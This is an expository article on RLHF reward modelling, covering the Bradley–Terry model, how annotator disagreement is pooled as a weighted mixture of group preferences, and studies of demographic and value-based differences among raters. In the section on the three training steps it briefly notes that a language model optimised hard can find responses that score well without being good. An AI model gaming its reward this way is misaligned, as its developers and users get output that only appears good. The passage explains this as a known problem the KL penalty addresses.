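# Modelling human feedback as a weighted mixture of sub-population preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback

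## How reward models are trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score. The language model then learns to write responses that get high scores. The method suits goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a helpful tone or a good summary.

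The comparisons come from many people with different preferences. One way to describe the pooled feedback is as a weighted mixture of group preferences, with each group weighted by the share of comparisons it supplies. The mixture's effect on a language model depends on how training turns each comparison into a number and on the standard method's assumptions about the people who made the comparisons.

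### The three steps

RLHF for language models took its standard form with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from a pretrained model, which had learnt to continue text from the internet. Such a model does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

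In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts, some of which the annotators also wrote.

In the second step, the fine-tuned model produces several responses to each prompt and annotators rank them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each of the roughly 33,000 prompts yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To make the reward model, they removed the last layer of a fine-tuned language model and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and response.

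The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces all the annotators in this step, scoring responses that none of them saw. It is an imperfect substitute, because a language model trained hard enough to raise the score can find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore reduce the score by a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from the model produced in step one.

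### From preferences to a number

A preference distribution gives, for each prompt x and each pair of responses y₁ and y₂, the probability that the first beats the second in an annotator's judgement. The usual notation is p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). A reward model supplies something simpler, one number r(x, y) for each response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that connects the two:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

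The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If y₁ has a reward of 5 and y₂ a reward of 3, the difference is 2 and σ(2) = 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, so the model predicts that y₁ wins 88 comparisons in 100. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds that y₁ wins. For a difference of 2, the odds are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2.

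The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 102 and 100 lead to the same prediction as rewards of 5 and 3, so a reward of 5 means nothing on its own. Training does not determine the zero point, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards to give the answers their annotators had written an average of 0.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. People have long used it to rank sports players from their wins and losses. The paper also describes a model that produces the formula, in which each option has a fixed value, each judgement adds a random disturbance to each value, and the option with the larger total wins. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve,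 the winning probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and says that using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are a single number. This interpretation seems right, but step three still relies entirely on a single number.

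### The training loss

Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. Write y_w for the response that won a comparison, y_l for the one that lost, and D for the dataset. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where E is the average over comparisons in D. If the reward model puts y₁ two points above y₂ and the annotator chose y₁, that comparison costs −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the annotator chose y₂, it costs about 2.13. A confident wrong prediction is expensive, and this stops the model from pushing rewards apart without limit whenever annotators split.

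The effect of a split is easiest to see when many annotators judge the same pair. Let p be the share who choose y₁, and let q be the probability that the reward model gives to that choice. The average loss on the pair is then

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

which is the form in which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the loss for a whole population. It is the sum of two quantities. The entropy of p measures how unpredictable the annotators' choices are in themselves, from zero when all of them choose alike to a maximum at an even split. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q measures the extra cost of predicting those choices with q when they actually follow p, and it is zero only when q equals p. Training has no influence on the entropy, so all it can do is bring the divergence down.

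Take a pair on which annotators split 70 to 30. The entropy is 0.61. A reward model with a gap of 2 between the responses predicts 0.88 and pays 0.73, of which 0.12 is divergence. The best gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and there the loss is 0.61 and cannot fall further. So for one pair on its own, the fitted gap is a record of how the vote went. (With many responses in play, one set of rewards has to fit all the votes at once, which is harder.)

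KL divergence turns up again in step three, as the measure of drift. Write π for the language model in training, π_ref for the model from step one, and β for a positive number that the developer picks. Step three looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the responses y drawn from π. A constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing here either, since it benefits all candidate models equally. The size of the gaps matters a great deal. At the optimum, the odds of the language model writing y₁ over y₂ are its original odds times e raised to the gap divided by β. Suppose the model from step one was equally likely to write either response, and the gap is the 0.85 that a 70–30 vote produces. With β = 1 the trained model writes y₁ over y₂ at odds of 7 to 3, the same as the vote. With β = 0.1 the odds are nearly 5,000 to 1. A weak penalty thus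 turns a moderate majority among annotators into near-certainty in the model's behaviour.

### Human comparisons in current models

Training has become more complex since InstructGPT, and other language models now do much of the judging. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert says one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. He reports that companies still see human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the balance of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown.

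Developers have disclosed some of their use of human preferences. Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models, but does not say how much of the training depends on it. NVIDIA gives more detail about its open Nemotron models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its researchers trained the reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of human-annotated comparisons; votes from Arena, a website where users compare the answers of unnamed models; and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a narrower use of RLHF, in which several rounds produce a "chat teacher", one of more than ten specialist models, and the final model learns to match each specialist in its own field. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar teacher for chat and human preferences,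 trained mainly with RLHF on a mix that included newly collected preference data.

The reward models in these Nemotron systems are generative, meaning they write a critique or a chain of reasoning about the responses before scoring them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses human comparisons to train both Bradley–Terry and generative reward models. Lambert still describes the Bradley–Terry kind as the most common. The change of design may matter less for the question of disagreement than one would expect, because *Nemotron 3 Nano* still trains its reward model on one right answer for each pair, comparing the model's predicted ranking of two responses with a "ground-truth" ranking.

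### Noise and disagreement

The standard method assumes that each comparison has one right answer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods suppose a true reward function that people's preferences reflect "up to noise". On this view, an annotator who picks the less popular response has either made a mistake or faced a close choice that happened to go the other way. Chakraborty and colleagues object that the assumption is restrictive and can suppress the preferences of minority groups.

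Two imaginary pools of 100 annotators bring out what is at stake. All of them judge the same pair of responses once.

In the first pool, each annotator picks y₁ with probability 0.7 whenever the question comes up, and y₂ otherwise. In the second pool, seventy annotators always pick y₁ and thirty always pick y₂, because they want different things from a response. The first pool splits about 70 to 30 because of noise in each annotator's choices, while the second splits exactly 70 to 30 because its annotators consistently disagree with each other.

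Reward-model training gives the same result for both pools, because the shares are the same and so the loss is too. The fitted gap is 0.85 in each case. The agreement rate, the usual check on annotation quality, is also the same, since two annotators picked at random give the same answer about 58% of the time in either pool (0.7² + 0.3²). The difference shows only when the same annotator judges the same pair again. Annotators repeat their first answer 58% of the time in the first pool and always in the second.

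The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probabilities whether the random disturbance varies from one occasion to the next or from one person to the next, so it can't be used to distinguish the two. Chakraborty and colleagues define the preference distribution as the share of people who prefer y₁, which treats each person's answer as fixed and attributes all variation to differences between people.

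It makes a large difference to the annotators, however. Suppose step three uses a weak penalty and the language model almost always writes y₁. Everyone in the first pool then gets the response they lean towards, but thirty people in the second pool almost always get the response they would have rejected.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show whether the annotators share one view. If all pairs were alike, it would fit annotators who share a view and act on it in about 84% of cases, but it would fit equally well a population in which 84% hold one settled view and 16% hold the opposite.

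*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, contains better evidence that much of the variation is noise. Agreement between the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. People with firmly opposed tastes would presumably not converge like that, although discussion can also lead people to defer, and a handful of colleagues judging summaries is a favourable case for agreement. Taking the majority answer of three annotators also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is weaker evidence of noise because a majority vote cancels out slips but also outvotes a consistent minority, so a pool with such a minority would show a similar rise.

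The same problem affects a test that Ouyang and colleagues ran to see whether their reward models generalised to new annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for annotators whose comparisons were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the models generalise to new individuals, but it provides little evidence about divisions that run through the whole workforce, since a fifth of the annotators will usually hold a similar mix of views to the rest, and all of them had passed the same screening test. The paper describes the resulting models as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly its annotators and researchers.

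## The population's preference as a weighted sum over groups

If seventy annotators always pick one response and thirty always pick the other, their preferences form a mixture of two groups with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Chakraborty and colleagues define the general case by averaging individual preferences within each group and then averaging over the groups.

### From one annotator to the aggregate

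For a fixed prompt x and pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, let I_h be 1 if annotator h prefers y₁ and 0 if h prefers y₂. I_h depends only on which response h prefers, not on how strongly h prefers it.

Next, divide the annotators into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one. Write q(h | u) for the probability that a comparison supplied by group u came from annotator h. The group's preference distribution is the average of its members' indicators:

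p_u(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ q(h | u) I_h, summing over the members h of group u.

If all members supply the same number of comparisons, p_u is the share of the group that prefers y₁. An annotator who supplies twice as many comparisons as the others counts twice in p_u.

The second average runs over the groups. The feedback weight η(u) is the probability that a comparison in the training data came from group u, and the weights add up to 1. The aggregate preference is

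p*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ η(u) p_u(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x).

Suppose 100 annotators each judge the pair once. Group A has 80 members, of whom 72 prefer y₁. Group B has 20 members, of whom 2 prefer y₁. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, the group preferences are 0.9 and 0.1, and

p* = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

A plain count gives the same answer, since 74 of the 100 annotators prefer y₁. The two must agree by the law of total probability. The probability that a comparison came from annotator h is η(u) q(h | u), so the two-stage average is the ordinary average over all annotators with the terms collected by group.

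The law holds for every division of the population. If the same hundred people are split by surname into two halves, and 40 of the first fifty and 34 of the second fifty prefer y₁, the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.68, which is 0.74 again. Each annotator can also be a separate group, with a hundred weights of 0.01 and a hundred preferences of 0 or 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in effect start from this finest division in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, where they define the population's preference as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. Pooled feedback on a single pair can therefore always be written as a weighted sum over groups, so writing it that way reveals nothing about the annotators.

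Using a single η(u) for the whole dataset makes a small assumption, that the chance of a comparison coming from group u is the same for every pair. The law of total probability allows the weights to change from one pair to the next, and they will change if, say, group A answers most of the programming prompts and group B most of the medical ones. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and lets the weights depend on the prompt.

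### From an identity to a model

The weighted sum says something about the annotators once one restricts what the p_u can be. The usual restrictions are that there are few groups, that each group has a single reward function r_u, and that members of a group differ from one another only by noise. If the noise is of the Bradley–Terry kind, the aggregate preference becomes

p*(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ η(u) σ(r_u(x, y₁) − r_u(x, y₂)).

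Fang and colleagues call this formula the Bradley–Terry mixture model and describe such models as "notoriously difficult to analyze". Researchers currently use it for reward modelling. For example, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from a population of "human types", each with its own reward function and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The number of groups has to be small for the model to rule out much. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, so a table of aggregate preferences has 45 entries that could in principle take any values. A Bradley–Terry group needs nine parameters, because only differences in reward matter, so two groups and the weight between them need 19. A two-group model therefore cannot produce most tables, and data could show it to be false. Each further group adds ten parameters, so a model with five groups has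 49, more than the number of entries in the table.

The weighted-sum model rules out some population preferences even with unlimited groups. Every reward function puts the responses in an order, and an order of three responses can agree with at most two of the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a". The three aggregate probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, with or without Bradley–Terry noise. For example, no mixture of people with reward functions can produce a population in which 90% prefer a to b, 90% prefer b to c and 90% prefer c to a.

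Noise and stable disagreement are as hard to tell apart within a group as in the whole pool. In the count above, group A's 0.9 comes from 72 members who prefer y₁ and 8 who prefer y₂, so if the members of a group must share one reward function, A is two groups. If A is a single Bradley–Terry group, all 80 members have the same reward gap of ln 9 (about 2.2) between the responses.

If the members of a group share a reward function and choose without noise, p_u can only be 0 or 1, or ½ for a tie. A Bradley–Terry group approaches this limit as its reward gaps grow: doubling the gap of 2.2 raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99, and multiplying it by five raises it to 0.99998. The choice between deterministic and Bradley–Terry groups affects how many groups a model needs. Leaving ties aside, two deterministic groups with weights 0.8 and 0.2 can only produce aggregates of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A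 modeller would have to add groups to match a vote of 74%, whereas two Bradley–Terry groups can produce it if one of them has a small reward gap.

Chakraborty and colleagues' definition gives each person a fixed answer, but their algorithm for finding groups treats people as noisy. It alternates between assigning each person to the group whose Bradley–Terry reward model makes that person's recorded choices most probable and refitting each reward model to the people assigned to it. Their smaller experiment, on film reviews, used simulated annotators who were deterministic, which real annotators are unlikely to be. One group supplied 80% of the comparisons and always chose the more positive text, as scored by a classifier. The other supplied 20% and always chose the shorter text.

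Modellers also differ over whether to assign people or individual comparisons to groups. The older statistical literature assigns people. *Modeling Preferences* (2023), a paper on rankings and ratings, describes the general assumption that there are K "preference ideologies" and each judge holds exactly one. Shen and colleagues instead assign each comparison to a group, so the same annotator can answer as a member of different groups from one comparison to the next. The formula for p* is the same in both cases.

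### Averages that resemble the mixture

Several other constructions in reward modelling combine preferences with weights, and it is easy to take them for this one.

The mixture averages the groups' preference probabilities, and averaging their rewards instead gives a different result. Suppose that, under the Bradley–Terry model, group A has weight 0.8 and a reward gap of 2.2 in favour of y₁, while group B has weight 0.2 and a gap of 2.2 in favour of y₂. The weighted average of the gaps is 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 2.2, or about 1.32, which gives a probability of σ(1.32) ≈ 0.79 that y₁ is preferred. The mixture gives 0.8 × σ(2.2) + 0.2 × σ(−2.2) ≈ 0.74. The two differ because the logistic function σ is nonlinear.

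Here the difference is small, but it can reverse the result. Let group B's gap in favour of y₂ grow from 2.2 to 10, so that its members almost never choose y₁. The mixture hardly moves, from 0.74 to 0.72, because B was already contributing only 0.02. The average gap falls to −0.24, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44, and y₂ is now ahead. In the mixture, a group can never shift the aggregate by more than its weight, however much its members care. (Whether strength of feeling ought to count, as it does in average utility, is a separate question.)

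A developer may also score each response on several objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, and add the scores with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A judge who applied these weights would accept a slightly less helpful response if it were much safer. In a mixture with the same weights, 80% of the comparisons come from people who look only at helpfulness and 20% from people who look only at safety, so nobody makes this trade-off. The formula for combined objectives adds the weighted scores inside σ, while the mixture formula adds the groups' weighted preference probabilities outside it.

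The two approaches also usually need different data. Shen and colleagues point out that multi-objective methods rely on ratings of each quality, which are expensive and fix the list of qualities in advance, while a mixture can be fitted to plain choices between two responses. But for two of their three training sets, they took ratings of responses on several qualities, turned the ratings on each quality into separate comparisons, and pooled them all. The "sub-populations" in that data are therefore criteria of judgement. Their good results on benchmarks covering several qualities are evidence that a mixture can separate criteria, but weaker evidence that it can separate groups of people.

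The mixture most closely resembles an ensemble, a set of reward models that a developer trains on the same data from different random starting points. Averaging the models' predictions gives a formula with the same form as the mixture. But the models disagree because the data are limited. Given unlimited comparisons of the pair in the example, and enough flexibility to fit them, every model would predict 0.74, even though the groups would still be at 0.9 and 0.1. An ensemble can nevertheless be used to build something like a mixture. Shen and colleagues describe HyRe, a method that trains an ensemble and then reweights its members for each user using a few examples.

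### Ancestry in statistics and economics

Mixtures of this kind are much older than RLHF. Statisticians call them latent class models when the data do not record who belongs to which group. *Latent Structure Models for Ranking Data* (Croon and Luijkx, 1993) discusses latent class extensions of the Bradley–Terry model for rankings, and *A Latent Class Binomial Logit Methodology* (1993) applies the idea to paired comparisons in a study of perceived risk.

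An earlier model of Croon's illustrates the weighted sum with real survey answers. Respondents ranked four political goals, including maintaining order and giving people more say in government. *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (2016) reproduces the fitted values, which divide the sample into two "materialist" groups, with 44.9% and 32.6% of respondents, and a "postmaterialist" group with 22.5%. Each group has a score for each goal, and differences between scores work like differences in reward. The table below shows the calculation of how often each group puts order above a say in government.

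| Group | Weight | Score for order minus score for say | Probability of preferring order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist 1 | 0.449 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| Materialist 2 | 0.326 | 2.91 | 0.95 |
| Postmaterialist | 0.225 | −1.32 | 0.21 |

The weighted sum is 0.73, almost the same as in the invented example. A reader couldn't tell from that figure alone that more than a fifth of the sample leans clearly the other way.

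Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *A mixture of experts model for rank data*, fitted a mixture to a poll on the 1997 Irish presidential election in which about 1,100 people stated their preferences among five candidates. The groups are voting blocs, each with its own probabilities of ranking the candidates in a given order. A voter's probability of belonging to each bloc depends on personal characteristics, of which age and satisfaction with the government mattered most. Gormley and Murphy chose not to let these characteristics also affect preferences within a bloc, because the blocs would then have been hard to interpret.

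Each respondent in these studies ranked several options, which revealed more about their own tastes than most reward modelling data does. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case of two Bradley–Terry groups and isolated comparisons, with no record of which comparisons came from the same type of user. Its formula for the probability of a vote is the two-group version of p*.

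Economists developed the same mathematics to model consumer choice. In a logit model, the probability of choosing an option depends on its attributes and on how much the consumer values each attribute; with two options, it is the Bradley–Terry formula. The mixed logit model lets those valuations vary across the population and averages the resulting probabilities. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace it to two 1980 papers, by Boyd and Mellman and by Cardell and Dunbar. The valuations may follow a continuous distribution, such as the normal, with no distinct groups, or take finitely many values, which gives a latent class model.

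McFadden and Train also prove that, under mild conditions, the mixed logit can approximate as closely as desired the choices of any population whose members each pick the option with the highest utility, whatever the distribution of their tastes. This flexibility is useful for predicting choices, but it also means that a mixture can fit well even when the population has no real groups. The theorem does not specify how many groups to use, although McFadden and Train cite simulations in which relatively few classes captured quite complex variation in tastes.

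### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) generalises the mixture from groups of people to "hidden context", meaning any information that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. The utility of a response depends on the hidden context, z. For a fixed z, the response with the higher utility always wins, and a tie counts as one half. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ in the pooled data is the average of these outcomes over the distribution of z. If z is the annotator's group, this is a mixture of groups that each choose deterministically.

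Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. In the example, 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, while the other 20% want the information. The pooled preference for mentioning the grant is therefore 0.2. Family income influences every answer but is not in the training data.

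Hidden context can also be the day of the week, the instructions an annotator was following, or even noise. If z consists of a normally distributed disturbance to the utility of each response, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older relative of Bradley–Terry. A framework that covers every unrecorded influence assumes little more than the law of total probability, so any claim about a particular influence needs separate evidence.

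Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for evidence of hidden context in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons released by Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response for half of the set and the more harmless one for the other half. When the halves are pooled, the instruction the annotators followed becomes hidden context. The researchers trained reward models that output a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. Unlike the disagreement in an ensemble, the spread of this distribution can remain even with unlimited data. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the responses account for, and attributed the rest to hidden context.

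With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. With another, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The values depend so much on the version that they mean little on their own, but with both versions r² was lower on the combined data than on either half. The researchers knew what they had hidden, but on an ordinary dataset a low r² would show only that something unrecorded was affecting the comparisons. It could be a division among the annotators, a difference in how they read the instructions, or inconsistency.

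## What counts as a sub-population

Chakraborty and colleagues write that differences in race, age, gender and similar markers lead to "natural sub-groups", each with its own preference distribution. Any set of people has an average preference, so a group's distribution p_u exists however one draws the groups. The mixture is informative only if p_u also describes the group's individual members, apart from noise.

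This requirement can be tested in two ways. If the members of a group share p_u and choose independently, two of them should agree on a pair as often as one of them would agree with their own earlier answer. Also, once an annotator's group is known, their answers to other pairs should not help predict their next answer. Few datasets ask a person the same question twice, so researchers mostly test the second prediction, which requires data that record who gave each answer.

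More than one division can meet the requirement, because if a group meets it, so does every part of that group, down to the single annotator. The useful division is the one that meets the requirement with the fewest groups.

### A group that describes none of its members

Suppose 100 annotators over the age of 55 each judge three pairs, and every pair offers a short answer and a detailed one. Fifty annotators always choose the short answer, and the other fifty always choose the detailed one. The group's p_u is 0.5 on each pair, although none of its members is indifferent. All 100 choose the same kind of answer three times running, but only about 25 would do so if they all shared p_u.

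When a group's members have opposite tastes, dividing them by taste gives two groups with preferences of 1 and 0, and the model then describes everybody. However, each group has less data. When a preference is near 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. With 400 comparisons, the error is 0.025. Dividing them equally among four groups leaves 100 per group and an error of 0.05. With sixteen groups, each has 25 comparisons and an error of 0.1, which is too large to tell a preference of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

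### Demographic groups

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a set of safety ratings. For one part of it, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most annotation projects.

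In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called this conversation unsafe. Most of the disagreement is within the two groups, since nine White raters called it unsafe and seven Black raters did not. The variance of the 48 verdicts (counting unsafe as 1 and anything else as 0) is about 0.250, and the difference between the groups contributes 0.028 of it, or 11%. Some of the remaining 89% may be noise, since each rater judged the conversation once, but Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a demographic divide. Across all their data, they found that ethnicity often mattered in combination with gender or with how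 harmful the conversation was. Studying such combinations can leave very few raters in each group. Dividing the 104 raters by five ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders gives 30 cells, with an average of three to four people in each.

Differences between demographic groups also appear when people compare chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models in conversation. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Participants chose their own topics, so part of the age effect may come from what they asked. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so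 a slight change in preference could move one of them several places. The authors work for Prolific, the company they used to recruit the participants.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) has a wider geographical range, with 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, rating the answers of 21 models. One model rose seven places in the ranking among participants from Africa, and another fell seven among those from Asia. However, which of the top ten models ranked best also varied between random samples of 100 participants, so some of the regional movement may be chance. People in the same country also had different favourites. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being chosen when it appeared with up to three others.

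Several studies find weaker demographic effects. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of ratings of offensive or hateful language. In one of them, 262 annotators supplied 13,036 ratings. Treating those ratings as independent would overstate the evidence about the effect of age, because many come from the same person. Maurer and colleagues therefore gave each annotator a separate baseline in their statistical model. In this model, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own in that dataset or in another with 1,385 annotators, although an earlier analysis of the 262-annotator dataset had found such effects. Some combinations of annotator and text characteristics did matter. For example, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so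 it could have missed modest differences.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured such effects in labels for posts about American elections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between ideology and labelling a post as hate speech was 0.17, and that between party and labelling it as conspiracy was 0.07. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions showing a given trait about equally often. This is limited evidence of agreement, because two groups can choose such actions equally often while disagreeing about individual cases.

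By contrast, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) traces part of the polarisation in toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity, and finds that this polarisation tends to be greater when groups' views on religion and toxic content are further apart. Findings are mixed partly because the tasks differ. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that demographics do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. It also warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average.

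Members of a demographic group can agree less with each other than with people outside it. *GRASP* (2023) compares agreement within and across demographic groups, using measures on which 0 is roughly chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one dataset, 18- to 30-year-olds from one region scored 0.063 among themselves and 0.100 with outsiders, so their age and region do not define a shared preference distribution.

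Nationality looks like a stronger candidate. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, took the answers of 500 people from five countries to an international survey of values and trained a classifier to guess each person's country. It was right 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. But a classifier can succeed even when compatriots disagree about nearly everything. Suppose that 60% of one country and 40% of another say yes to each of 100 unrelated questions. Two compatriots then agree on a question 52% of the time and two people from different countries 48% of the time. Yet counting a person's yeses identifies the country in about 98% of cases, because small differences add up over 100 questions. Agarwal and colleagues themselves stress the diversity within each country, and they designed their dataset to preserve it. (Its half a million comparisons are synthetic: language models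 wrote them from the survey answers, so they are not independent evidence of how people compare responses.)

### Stated values and clusters of answers

If demographic markers are only a proxy for values, asking people about their values directly might be better. Before the PRISM conversations began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much it mattered to them that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a response. People who state the same priorities may therefore still choose differently, although the conversations or the design of the task could also have weakened the correlation.

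Another approach is to ignore what people say about themselves and group those who answer alike. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches on six datasets in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They trained a language model to predict a person's ratings from the text alone, then from the text plus either the person's demographics or some of their earlier ratings, which is close to the check described above. On their four large datasets, earlier ratings always improved the predictions. Demographics helped little, except in a survey of American political opinion, where party allegiance was highly informative. The best predictions generally came from combining demographics with a written profile of the person's values, which another model had inferred from the earlier ratings. A person's other answers therefore help predict their ratings even when their demographic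 group is known, which would not happen if everyone in the group shared a preference distribution.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into clusters by these profiles. On DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the predictive information in people's earlier ratings, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Every demographic group was spread almost evenly across the clusters. In the political survey, however, the clusters largely matched the division between liberals and conservatives, even though the clustering did not use information about who was liberal or conservative. On hate speech and moral judgements, clusters kept less of the information, though still at least 20%. The researchers tested the clusters on new people, so the results don't merely reflect the fact that a clustering algorithm always returns some clusters.

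The two DICES clusters differ mainly in how readily people call something toxic. A strict rater and a lenient one may label every conversation differently and still agree on which of two responses is worse, because general strictness affects both responses equally and cancels out in a comparison. Ratings can therefore exaggerate how much people would disagree in the comparisons used to train a reward model.

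Comparisons can also hide disagreement if the responses are too alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models in the usual way. On average, only 15% of the sets contained even one response that expressed traditional rather than secular values. A devout annotator and a secular one who judged the other sets could seem to belong to the same group. People who share a preference distribution over one set of pairs may therefore differ on another.

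### Groups of one

If each annotator is treated as a group of one, there can be no disagreement between members. The remaining variation is each person's own inconsistency, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured by how much a person's answers varied within a theme. Most annotators varied less than a random baseline. Inconsistency differed by degree from person to person, and there was no separate set of bad annotators for a developer to remove.

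The difficulty is data. Zhang and colleagues compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and with Anthropic's HH-RLHF:

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Median per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 |

Nineteen comparisons are far too few to fit a separate reward function that covers every subject a user might raise. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) adds that the number of examples varies considerably between annotators, so some people would have much worse models than others. Individual models are feasible only if they share information, for instance by having most of their parameters in common, which again assumes that people resemble each other in a limited number of ways.

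### Labelling instructions

Labelling instructions can also define groups, as in the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF. The developer then knows which comparisons belong to each group. But people following the same instruction can still disagree about what is harmful, so they may not share a preference distribution. How much they disagreed cannot be measured from the released data, because the comparisons do not include annotator identities and each prompt had only one annotator.

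*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset as a "relatively preference homogeneous" control because it has no demographic labels. A dataset without such labels may still contain demographic disagreement, and this one contains two standards of judgement.

### Continuous variation

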